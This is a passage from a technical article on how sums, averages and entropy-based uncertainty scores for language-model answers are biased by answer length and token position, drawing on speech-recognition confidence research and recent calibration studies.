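# Length and position biases in entropy-based uncertainty signals for abstention and deference

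## Uncertainty scores and the decisions they trigger

An uncertainty score is a number that a program computes for a language model's answer, where a higher value means the model seems less sure. A confidence score is the same number with its sign reversed. Operators use these scores to decide when a system should abstain or defer. In abstention, the system withholds an answer whose score passes a threshold, and the user sees something like "I don't know". In deferral, which some papers call escalation, the system hands the case to a stronger model or to a person.

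Many common uncertainty scores come from the probabilities that the model assigns to pieces of text as it writes. The model already produces these probabilities during generation, so recording them takes almost no extra computation. However, a score can rise or fall with the length of an answer, or with the position of something in the answer or the prompt, even when the risk of error stays the same. Speech recognition engineers encountered the length problem in the 1990s and used normalization to reduce it, but did not eliminate it.

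### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token is about four characters long, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the text written so far, and these probabilities sum to one. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats this until it picks a marker that ends the answer.

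Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, describe the process as a tree. The root is the empty text, each branch adds one token, and each branch carries the probability of that token after the path that leads to it. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole answer as the product along its path:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

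Here x is the prompt, y is an answer of n tokens, including the end marker, and y with the subscript "<i" means the tokens before the i-th. The product of many probabilities below one soon becomes tiny, so programs add their logarithms instead.

### The basic scores

The **summed score** is the negative log-probability of the whole answer:

$$S(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.105 nats to the sum, and a token with probability 0.1 adds 2.303 nats. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms; some papers use base 2 and report bits instead (one nat is about 1.44 bits). *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) lists this score as maximum sequence probability.

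Dividing S(y) by the number of tokens, n, gives the **length-normalized score**, S(y)/n. Many papers call it log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. Perplexity and its logarithm rank answers in the same order.

**Token entropy** measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens at one step. The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary:

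$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Mean token entropy is the average of these values over the n steps of the answer.

**Predictive entropy** applies the same formula one level up, to whole answers:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} S\left(y^{(k)}\right)$$

Nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers estimate entropy by drawing K answers from the model and averaging their summed scores. Any effect of length on the summed scores therefore also affects the estimate. A common variant averages the length-normalized scores instead.

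**Semantic entropy**, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is entropy over meanings. A program groups sampled answers that mean the same thing, adds up the probability p(c | x) in each group c, and computes

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Herbold and Lemmerich use the example of asking a model for the capital of Scotland. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the model answers "It is Edinburgh" half the time, "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" 40% of the time and "It is Glasgow" 10% of the time. The predictive entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats. The first two wordings mean the same thing, so the split over meanings is 0.9 to 0.1. The semantic entropy is therefore only 0.33 nats, and most of the predictive entropy comes from differences in phrasing.

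### Two quantities that papers call "entropy"

The literature uses the word "entropy" loosely, both for the entropy of a distribution and for the log-probability of the answer the model produced. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 at a single step, the entropy of that step is 0.33 nats whichever token comes out. The negative log-probability is 0.105 nats if the likely token comes out and 2.303 nats if the unlikely one does. Entropy is the average negative log-probability over everything the model might have written.

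If the system draws an answer at random from the model's own distribution, the summed score of that answer is an unbiased estimate of predictive entropy, but a very noisy one because it uses a single sample. If the system instead takes the most probable token at every step, the summed score is no longer an unbiased estimate, because the negative log-probability of the top token can never exceed the entropy of that step.

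The probability of a model's answer and the entropy can also change independently in practice. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, prompted GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model five times per prompt for random outcomes such as a coin flip or a die roll. When they added explicit wording about randomness to the rock-paper-scissors prompt, the mean probability of GPT-4.1's throw hardly changed (from 0.52 to 0.50), but the mean entropy fell from 1.29 to 0.66 bits.

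The experiment also distinguishes both quantities from the risk of error. A fair die roll has an entropy of 2.58 bits even though none of the six answers is wrong, so high entropy can mean just that many answers are acceptable. GPT-4.1 answered "4" every time, with an entropy of 0.28 bits on the plain prompt.

### From a score to a decision

In 1970, C. K. Chow derived what is now the standard rule for when a classifier, a system that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, should abstain, or decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a correct label and d for abstaining, where d is between 0 and 1. If the most probable label has probability p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when 1 − p is at most d and abstain otherwise. With d = 0.2, it answers only when its top label has a probability of at least 0.8. Chow proved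 that no other rule gives fewer errors at the same rate of abstention, provided that the probabilities are accurate. The same rule applies to deferral if d is the penalty for getting a second opinion plus the probability that the second opinion is also wrong.

The quantity 1 − p is an uncertainty score, and d is its threshold. Length doesn't affect the score, because every answer is a single choice from the same list. If the probabilities are accurate, any label given a probability of 0.8 is right four times in five.

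For a written answer, 1 − p(y | x) is the probability that the model would have written anything else, including a paraphrase, so it can't be read as the probability of error. The probability p(y | x) is a product of n factors, none above one, and the model also divides its probability among all the wordings of the same answer. For a paragraph, 1 − p(y | x) is therefore close to 1 even when every likely paragraph is correct. Applying Chow's rule to sequences requires another estimate of the probability of being correct, and the scores defined above are the usual substitutes.

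### Measuring how well a score works

Two numbers describe a system at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and the error among accepted answers is the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers the error. This error and the measures below depend on a grader, which is the rule, metric or model that labels answers correct or incorrect.

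Suppose a grader has checked five answers with uncertainty scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the answers with scores 3 and 5 are wrong. Accepting answers with scores up to 3 gives 60% coverage and an error rate of one in three. Lowering the threshold to 2 gives 40% coverage and no errors.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates wrong answers from correct ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The example has two wrong and three correct answers, which gives six pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

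AUROC needs a yes-or-no label, and a translation or a summary is rarely just right or wrong. For such tasks Vashurin and colleagues use the prediction-rejection ratio. It starts from a curve that plots the average quality of the remaining answers as the system rejects more and more of them, most uncertain first. The ratio compares the area under that curve with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always rejects the worst answer first:

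$$PRR = \frac{AUC_{unc} - AUC_{rnd}}{AUC_{oracle} - AUC_{rnd}}$$

In the example, accuracy starts at 0.6 and becomes 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 as the system rejects answers one at a time. If we take the plain average of those five points as the area, the score gets 0.80, the oracle 0.87 and random rejection 0.60, so the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the score matches the oracle, 0 means it matches random rejection, and a score that rejects the correct answers first has a negative ratio.

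Both summary measures depend only on how a score ranks the answers, so a good value for either does not guarantee that a single threshold carries the same risk for every kind of answer.

### Length bias and position bias

Length bias means that the same score corresponds to different risks of error in short and long answers. For example, a chatbot asked for the capital of Scotland might generate "Edinburgh" for a person who wants one word and "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." for a person who wants a full sentence. If the first answer is one token and the second is seven, excluding the end marker, and every token has a probability of 0.9, the summed negative log probabilities are 0.11 and 0.74. A system that abstains above 0.5 would answer the first person but not the second, even though both answers make the same claim.

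Dividing by length fixes this toy case, because both averages are 0.105, but it can introduce the opposite bias in real text. Vashurin and colleagues examined German-to-English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The summed score rose with translation length, while perplexity and mean token entropy fell. Translation quality stayed nearly flat across lengths on three automatic metrics, so on that data the sum makes long translations look too risky and the averages make them look too safe.

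Position bias means that the same uncertainty score corresponds to different risks of error depending on the position of the uncertain token, the evidence or the answer option. For example, a model asked when a bridge opened answers, "The bridge opened in 1932." It might have split its probability evenly between "The" and "It" at the first word, and between 1932 and 1933 at the last. Token entropy is 0.69 nats in both places, but only the second split affects whether the date is correct.

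### What access each score needs

| Score | Token log-probabilities needed | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Summed score | Those of the tokens produced | No |
| Length-normalized score | Those of the tokens produced | No |
| Mean token entropy | Those of every candidate token at each step | No |
| Predictive entropy | Those of the tokens produced, in every sample | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Same as predictive entropy, or none if the program only counts samples per meaning | Yes, plus a test for sameness of meaning |

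Providers that return token log-probabilities ("logprobs") usually return only the top few candidates. Toney-Wails and Wails found in 2025 that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed at most the 20 most probable tokens, so they grouped the remaining probability into one artificial "other" token. This grouping makes the computed entropy slightly too low.

By late 2026 many leading commercial models had stopped returning even that much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the logprobs settings unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers can't get token probabilities from those two. Even models that allow the request can return partial results. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers testing several GPT-5 models sometimes got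 the log-probability of the chosen token but a server error when they requested two or more candidates. With only the chosen token's log-probability, developers can compute a summed score but not token entropy.

Anthropic offers a layer that lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for logprobs, and the logprobs field in the response is always empty.

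Google added logprobs to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but later withdrew the feature. When a developer posting as J_Kvt asked about the missing logprobs (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), a reply on Google's forum confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in September 2026 Google restricted the 2.5 models to existing users. The forum reply predates Gemini 4, which came out in October.

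Repeated sampling remains possible on all of these services, but with less control than before. Anthropic's layer returns one answer per request and, for Claude 4.7 and later, rejects any temperature (the setting that controls randomness) below 1. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom temperatures, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model, so an entropy estimated from samples describes the model at the provider's settings.

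For closed models without logprobs, the remaining option is the counting form of semantic entropy. Researchers who want the full distribution at every step run open-weight models themselves. Vashurin and colleagues, for example, used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EuroLLM 9B, all far smaller than the commercial systems people use every day.

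## How speech recognition met the length problem

By the 1990s, engineers were computing confidence scores for speech recognizers, the programs that turn audio into text. They combined probabilities for very short stretches of sound into one score for a word or sentence, much as programs now combine token probabilities into a score for an answer.

A recognizer of that period used units of three sizes. A frame is a short slice of audio, and a new one typically starts every 10 milliseconds. A phone is a single speech sound, such as the "f" in "funds", and usually lasts several frames. A word is a sequence of phones from a pronunciation dictionary. For each frame, a neural network estimated the posterior probability of every phone, which is its probability given the audio. A hidden Markov model specified which phones could follow one another, limiting the output to words in the dictionary. A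 search then found the best-fitting words and assigned each frame to one phone.

A speech recognizer can only output words in its dictionary, even when the speaker says something else. Williams and Renals (1999), in *Confidence Measures from Local Posterior Probability Estimates*, describe a recording in which the recognizer produced "better one" for "bedouin" because its dictionary lacked that word. Noise and background music also cause errors. A confidence score lets the system reject a doubtful word, which is abstention on a small scale.

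### Normalizing by frames and then by phones

Bernardis and Bourlard (1998), in *Improving Posterior Based Confidence Measures in Hybrid HMM/ANN Speech Recognition Systems*, compared several ways of building such a score. The simplest adds up the log-posteriors of a phone q over its frames, from the first frame b to the last frame e:

$$C_{\text{sum}}(q) = \sum_{n=b}^{e} \log p(q \mid x_n)$$

Here xₙ is the audio at frame n. This is the summed score with its sign reversed and frames in place of tokens. Values closer to zero mean more confidence, and extra frames can only lower the total. If every frame has a posterior of 0.8, a phone of three frames scores −0.67 and a phone of twelve frames scores −2.68. A single threshold therefore tends to accept short phones and reject long ones, and Bernardis and Bourlard blamed this bias for the score's poor results.

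Dividing the sum by the number of frames removes the effect in this example. For a whole word, however, there are two ways to divide. Frame averaging adds up the log-posteriors of all the frames in the word and divides by their number. Phone averaging, which Bernardis and Bourlard called a double normalization, first averages over the frames of each phone and then over the J phones of the word:

$$C_{\text{phone}}(w) = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \left( \frac{1}{e_j - b_j + 1} \sum_{n=b_j}^{e_j} \log p(q_j \mid x_n) \right)$$

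The difference matters when a word contains a brief phone that fits the audio badly. For example, a wrong word might have phones of 10, 8 and 2 frames with mean log-posteriors of −0.5, −0.5 and −4, while correct words score −0.8 on every frame.

| Word | Sum | Frame average | Phone average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word, 20 frames | −17 | −0.85 | −1.67 |
| Correct word, 20 frames | −16 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
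| Correct word, 40 frames | −32 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

The sum makes the long correct word look far worse than the wrong one. Frame averaging ranks the words correctly, but the gap is only 0.05. Phone averaging widens the gap to 0.87, because each frame of the two-frame phone now has a weight of 1/6 instead of 1/20.

Bernardis and Bourlard suggested why the evidence against a wrong word often sits in only a few frames. The wrong word may share most of its phones with the right one and have a few extra. The recognizer must fit the extra phones somewhere, and the best overall match usually squeezes them into as few frames as the model allows. Averaging over all the frames then dilutes the evidence from those few.

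They tested the scores on PHONEBOOK, a collection of single words spoken over the telephone, and BREF, which contains French sentences read aloud. In each test set they kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, then counted how often a threshold rejected a correct one or accepted an incorrect one. Phone averaging beat frame averaging on both collections. On PHONEBOOK, as the threshold tightened from its most lenient setting, the phone average at first rejected only wrong words. Using the same score to choose among the recognizer's five best guesses cut the word error rate by 34%. The advantage shrank when the dictionary listed several pronunciations per word, since the extra pronunciations also helped wrong words fit the audio.

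### Why long hypotheses looked improbable

Williams and Renals traced the bias toward short outputs to an assumption in the recognizer's mathematics. Their system estimated the probability of a phone sequence by multiplying one posterior per frame:

$$P(q_1, \ldots, q_N \mid X) \approx \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(q_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

An exact product would also condition each factor on the phones in the earlier frames. Neighboring frames usually belong to the same sound, so if one frame is an "f", the next very probably is too. The approximation leaves out this dependence and so counts the same uncertainty again at every frame. Suppose each frame has a posterior of 0.9 and the frames are either all right or all wrong together. The probability that they are all right is 0.9 for any number of frames, but the product is 0.81 for two frames and 0.35 for ten. According to Williams and Renals, the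 independence assumption means that a hypothesis's probability is "always underestimated", and normalizing by duration counteracts the resulting preference for short hypotheses.

They adopted phone averaging for words, but their examples show that it magnifies brief mismatches, including those that come from a faulty dictionary. The dictionary entry for "funds" included a "d" that one speaker left out. The recognizer still found the right word, but it had to fit the missing sound in somewhere and gave the two phones that make up the "d" about four frames. Those phones scored −3.67 and −4.56, which lowered the word's phone average from −0.16 to −1.53. The wrong output "better one" scored −1.35, so a threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject the correct "funds".

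Even after acoustic scores were normalized for length, a word's duration could still help predict whether it had been recognized correctly. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, Gillick, Ito and Young (1997) fitted a regression to predict whether each recognized word was correct. Its inputs included the word's duration and an acoustic score already averaged over frames. With the other inputs held fixed, longer words were more likely to be correct in read English news and English telephone calls, but less likely to be correct in Mandarin calls. Duration made almost no difference in Spanish calls. Gillick and colleagues found the Mandarin result puzzling because longer words are normally easier to recognize. A fixed correction for duration would have been wrong for at least one of these collections.

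### Entropy and the particular hypothesis

Bernardis and Bourlard also tried entropy. For each frame they computed how widely the network spread its probability over the phones, then averaged over the segment. This worked poorly at the phone level, so they did not report word results.

Frame entropies depend only on the audio, so two candidate words that cover the same frames get the same entropy, even if one fits well and the other badly. For example, the network may assign almost all the probability to "n" while the dictionary forces the recognizer to output "d". Entropy is then low even though the output is wrong, whereas the log-posterior of "d" is strongly negative.

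The results of Williams and Renals fit this explanation. They tested on news sentences dictated in a quiet office and on about three hours of broadcast news. For words, the phone-averaged posterior had an AUROC of 0.69 on dictation and 0.75 on broadcasts, compared with 0.61 and 0.66 for entropy. They then removed the dictionary and the word-level language model so the recognizer output phones directly. Entropy's AUROC on phones rose from 0.69 to 0.80 for dictation and from 0.69 to 0.76 for broadcasts. Without the dictionary, more of the errors came from unclear audio, which entropy can detect.

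A score that ranks words better than chance may still not justify rejecting any of them. On the dictated news, where 15.4% of the words were wrong, no threshold on any of the scores reduced the combined number of wrong words accepted and correct words rejected. On the broadcasts, rejecting the 10.2% of words with the least confident phone-averaged scores cut that total by 11.6%.

### From phones to subword tokens

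Most recent recognizers are end-to-end systems, in which one neural network maps audio to text without a pronunciation dictionary. They usually output subword tokens, as language models do, so an application that highlights doubtful words must combine each word's token scores into one. If a word's tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, the mean is 0.80, the minimum is 0.50 and the product is 0.45. Of these three measures, only the product automatically falls as a word gains tokens.

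Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared the sum, minimum and average of token log-probabilities on four English test sets. On crowd-sourced recordings, where the recognizer made the most errors, the AUROC was 0.65 for the sum, 0.63 for the minimum and 0.61 for the average. The average did slightly better than the sum on recorded TED talks, but across all four sets and three evaluation measures it was significantly worse than both alternatives. Words with more tokens were wrong more often, so averaging removed information about length that helped predict errors.

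Summing could also penalize long words too much, as it did when Oneață and colleagues added up token entropies, which are larger than the negative log-probabilities of the top tokens. They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant learned from labeled data before turning them into probabilities. On the TED talks, temperature scaling raised the AUROC of summed entropy from 0.78 to 0.84. Average entropy gained less and ended at 0.82.

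Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, worked on a different kind of normalization. They rescaled entropy by its largest possible value, which depends on the size of the vocabulary, so that every score ran from 0 to 1. They also replaced ordinary entropy with Tsallis entropy, which has an adjustable parameter α:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\left(1 - \sum_v p_v^{\alpha}\right)$$

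With α below 1, unlikely alternatives count for more, which helps when a network is overconfident. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.98 to one token and 0.02 to another, from a vocabulary of 128. On Laptev and Ginsburg's exponential scale, ordinary entropy gives a confidence of 0.91, and Tsallis entropy with α = 1/3 gives 0.67.

They tested two common designs, connectionist temporal classification (CTC) and the recurrent neural network transducer (RNN-T), on the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. For the CTC system, averaging the Tsallis scores within a word gave an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.88 for the minimum and 0.85 for the product of the top probabilities. For the RNN-T system, the minimum did best, at 0.86, against 0.80 for the average. The minimum was 1.5 to 4 times as good as the product of top probabilities at detecting wrong words. On recordings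 of pure noise, the methods could filter out up to 40% of the invented words while rejecting 5% of correct words in normal speech.

They also counted errors by word length on LibriSpeech's easier test set:

| Tokens in the word | CTC: words | CTC: wrong | RNN-T: words | RNN-T: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 25,576 | 1.1% | 40,310 | 1.0% |
| 3–4 | 15,316 | 2.0% | 9,220 | 3.3% |
| 5–6 | 8,771 | 3.3% | 2,827 | 4.2% |
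| More than 6 | 2,932 | 5.5% | 238 | 7.6% |

Error rates rise with word length in both systems, but Laptev and Ginsburg argued that long words are too rare for the choice of aggregation to matter much. Their argument is convincing for the RNN-T system, where words of more than six tokens account for about 18 of some 840 errors, but less so for the CTC system, where they account for about 160 of some 1,040. The difference comes largely from the vocabularies. The CTC system had only 128 tokens and needed three per word on average, while the RNN-T system had 1,024 and needed 1.8, so the same spoken word can count as long in one system and short in the other.

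A score for a whole utterance needs another round of aggregation. In *Learning Word-Level Confidence for Subword End-to-End ASR*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to predict whether each word was correct and averaged its outputs over the utterance. When the average fell below 0.85, a phone sent the recording to a larger system on a server. On map queries with rare names, the word error rate was 17.9% for the phone alone and 9.7% for the server. The combination reached 9.6% while keeping 53% of the queries on the phone.

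The average can hide one bad word in a long query, just as an average over frames can hide one bad phone. If two words have a confidence of 0.95 and a misheard name has 0.4, the average is 0.77 and the query goes to the server. If nine words have a confidence of 0.95 instead of two, the average is 0.90 and the query stays on the device with the same mistake.

### Deleted words

A speech recognizer can wrongly insert, substitute or delete words. Confidence scores for output words can't directly cover deletions, because a deleted word isn't in the output. If the speaker says "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" and the recognizer drops "not", every remaining word is correct and may have a high confidence score.

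CTC and RNN-T systems leave some trace of a missing word. They have a blank token that adds no text, and when they miss a word, they output blanks where its tokens belonged. Laptev and Ginsburg still excluded blanks from their word scores, because including them would have mixed information about deleted tokens into the confidence of the remaining words. They also removed deletions from their evaluation, as Gillick and colleagues had done in 1997.

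An average of word confidences estimates the share of output words that are correct, which can differ widely from the accuracy of the transcript. If a speaker says ten words and the recognizer drops three but gets the other seven right, every output word is correct, but the word error rate is 30%.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence*, tried to fill this gap at Google. Their network used a Poisson distribution to predict the expected number of missing words before the first output word, between each pair of adjacent words, and after the last. It also estimated the probability that the whole utterance was free of errors. In one example, the recognizer dropped the street name "upsal" and misheard the next word. A network trained only on word correctness gave the misheard word a confidence of 0.62, while the network trained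 on both additional tasks gave it 0.24.

Predicting deletions brought small gains overall. On voice searches, it raised the AUROC for detecting utterances with errors from 0.765 to 0.767, while adding the utterance-level task instead raised the AUROC to 0.810. Predicting deletions helped more with estimating the word error rate, where it reduced the typical estimation error from 0.226 to 0.216.

### Beam search and word length in 2026

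Many recognizers use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts at once and ranks them by their summed log-probabilities. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, point out that the search may choose a token that looks unlikely at its own step because the rest of the transcript fits well. A token that ranks second at its step can't have a probability above 0.5, and one that ranks third can't exceed 1/3, so when such a token is correct, its raw probability understates how reliable it is.

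Their remedy is a network with about 400 parameters that estimates confidence in each word. Its inputs are the word's summed log-probability, the worst rank among its tokens, the summed scores of the words before and after it, and the number of tokens in the word. They evaluated it by maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between average confidence and the share of correct words in any group of words with similar confidence. On LibriSpeech, the network lowered this error to 8.2%, from 17.9% for averaged token probabilities.

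When Jia and Van hamme removed the number of tokens from the inputs, the maximum calibration error rose to 17.2%. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.899 to 0.897, and the average calibration error stayed at 0.35%. Anyone looking only at those last two measures would have concluded that word length hardly mattered and missed the badly misleading scores for one group of words.

Averaged token probabilities still ranked words better than the network did, with an AUROC of 0.931. When Jia and Van hamme trained the network on audiobooks and tested it on crowd-sourced recordings, its maximum calibration error was 32.8%. Like Gillick and colleagues nearly three decades earlier, they excluded deletions.

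### Whisper's retry rule

Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, uses a length-normalized score to decide whether to decode a stretch of audio again. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes how it handles long recordings in 30-second windows. Whisper first decodes a window at temperature 0, using beam search. If the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1, equivalent to a geometric mean token probability of about 0.37, it decodes the window again at a temperature of 0.2, and continues in steps of 0.2 up to 1.0.

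Whisper also retries if gzip, a common compression program, shrinks the text by a factor of more than 2.4. Recognizers sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and repeated text compresses well. An average log-probability can miss this failure because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict.

The average can miss other errors in a full window. Suppose three invented tokens have log-probabilities of −4 and all the others have −0.1. In a window of five tokens, the average is −2.44 and Whisper tries again. In a window of 100 tokens, the average is −0.22 and Whisper keeps the invented words.

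The evidence for the retry rule is weaker than its wide use might suggest. Radford and colleagues added their decoding rules one at a time on seven sets of long recordings. Adding retries to beam search left the word error rate unchanged on every set, at an average of 10.6%. A further rule lowered the average to 10.2%. It treats a window as silent if the model gives its "no speech" token a probability above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1. With all the rules in place, Whisper still got stuck in loops, skipped the first or last words of a segment and sometimes produced text unrelated to the audio.

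OpenAI's *Transcriptions*, the reference page for its transcription service, still describes a rule of this kind. If the temperature is set to 0, the system uses log-probability to raise it until certain thresholds are met.

### What carries over to text generation

Averaging over too many small units can cause the same problem in text. A wrong date may occupy one or two tokens of a long answer, so an average over the whole answer can hide it, as frame averaging hid the two-frame phone. Phone averaging worked because the recognizer had already located the start and end of each phone. A language model's answer has no equally natural unit between the token and the whole answer, so a program must find the claims before it can score them separately.

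Omissions are a problem in both speech recognition and language generation. If a language model leaves a drug interaction out of a list, no token in the answer represents it. A score can reflect the omission only if the model gave some probability to mentioning the interaction, which would lower the probability of the token it wrote instead.

The finding about entropy carries over only in part. Token entropy does not depend on which token the model picks, so it has the same limitation as frame entropy. But a language model predicts each token from the earlier ones, so a poor choice can change the entropy of every later step. In the recognizers of the 1990s, the frame entropies stayed the same whatever words the recognizer output.

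The original argument for length normalization applies to speech recognizers like the one Williams and Renals used, which multiplied frame probabilities as if the frames were independent and so underestimated the probability of the whole sequence. A language model conditions each token on all the earlier ones, so it has no such underestimate to correct, and dividing by length needs a different justification.

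Length also means something different in speech recognition than in chatbot answers. All candidate transcripts of a recording must account for the same stretch of audio. A person can transcribe the recording correctly, and a program can then label each output word right or wrong. Such labels let Jia and Van hamme's network learn what token count implies about errors. A question to a chatbot may have both a good one-word answer and a good one-page answer, with no single reference to align them to.

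## How sums, averages and worst-token scores depend on length

To score an answer, a program combines one number per token into a single score, usually by adding the numbers up, averaging them or keeping the worst. Each method makes the score depend on the answer's length in a different way, and much of the resulting bias follows from the arithmetic.

### Why summed scores grow with length

The summed score is the total of the tokens' surprisals, where a token's surprisal is its negative log-probability. Probabilities never exceed one, so surprisals are never negative and an extra token cannot lower the summed score. An answer of n tokens with an average surprisal of 0.1 nats has a summed score of 0.1n nats.

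Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) write in *Semantic Uncertainty* that a sequence's probability shrinks exponentially with its length, so its negative log-probability grows linearly. The growth is exactly proportional to length only if the average surprisal per token stays the same in longer answers. If later tokens are easier to predict, the sum still rises, but more slowly.

A summed score grows with length even when the model's token probabilities are perfect. A perfect model of a fair coin would give ten tosses a summed score of 6.9 nats and twenty tosses 13.9, and both numbers correctly measure how improbable the exact sequence is. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest in *Language Model Cascades* (2024) that the length bias arises because token probabilities are imperfect and the errors compound over a long answer. Such errors can make the bias worse, but it exists without them.

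Predictive entropy grows for a similar reason. It is the average summed score of answers drawn from the model. At any step, the average surprisal over everything the model might write next is the token entropy, H with the subscript i. Adding up the steps gives

$$H(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i\right]$$

where N is the length of a sampled answer, which varies from sample to sample. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove this identity and split the total into uncertainty about when the answer will stop and uncertainty about its content at a given length. If the entropy per step is about the same everywhere, predictive entropy is that value times the average length.

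Predictive entropy depends on the length of the answers the model tends to give to a prompt. A request for an essay can therefore have a much higher predictive entropy than a request for a date, even if the model knows the essay's subject better.

Cheng and colleagues compared base models, trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests. On story prompts, instruction tuning cut the entropy per token of Gemma 3 12B from 2.08 to 0.80 nats, but its predictive entropy rose from 692 to 892 nats because its stories were longer. Dividing predictive entropy by entropy per token gives an average length of about 330 tokens before tuning and 1,120 after. The tuned model therefore looked less certain by predictive entropy, even though it had far fewer plausible choices at each step.

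### Where length-normalized entropy came from

Dividing by length needs a different justification for language models than for speech recognition. The usual reference, *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020), studies translation and speech recognition with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models.

Their reason was comparability. Distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than distributions over short ones, so they divided every measure by length in order to compare sequences of different lengths. They took the idea from information theory, where the entropy rate of a source is its entropy per symbol. For K sampled answers, where the k-th has a length of n with the subscript k, they gave two estimates:

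$$\hat{H}_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{S(y^{(k)})}{n_k} \qquad\qquad \hat{H}_{\text{tok}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} H_i^{(k)}$$

The first uses only the probabilities of the tokens in each sample. The second uses the full distribution at every step, which makes it steadier when K is small but less sensitive to the particular answers in the sample.

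Making scores comparable across lengths is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't establish that entropy per token tracks the risk of error. Kuhn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that averaging log-probabilities had worked in practice but had "little theoretical justification". They interpret averaging as assuming that the expected uncertainty of an answer doesn't depend on its length. That is sometimes roughly true, but it fails on tasks such as TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short reference answers, if the grader requires an exact match. A long answer is then less likely to match, so normalization removes a useful sign of likely error.

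The order of averaging also matters. Suppose a model gives two sampled answers, one of 2 tokens with a summed score of 2 nats and one of 98 tokens with a summed score of 9.8 nats. Malinin and Gales's first formula averages the two per-token scores, 1.0 and 0.1, and gives 0.55. Dividing the total score by the total number of tokens gives 0.12. Cheng and colleagues explain that the first method weights every answer equally, while the second weights every token equally. A few very short samples can therefore dominate the result of the first method.

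### How averages hide a doubtful token

Suppose an answer has n tokens, of which n − 1 have an ordinary surprisal a and one has a much higher surprisal d. Its length-normalized score is

$$\frac{S(y)}{n} = a + \frac{d - a}{n}$$

The doubtful token raises the sum by d − a at any length, but it raises the average by only (d − a)/n. If ordinary tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the doubtful one has 0.30, the average rises by 0.115 nats in a 10-token answer and by 0.012 nats in a 100-token answer.

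This dilution especially affects factual answers. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model may be rightly confident about articles and other grammatical words, while the tokens that matter are those that name a person or a place. Each additional grammatical word reduces the name's weight in the average.

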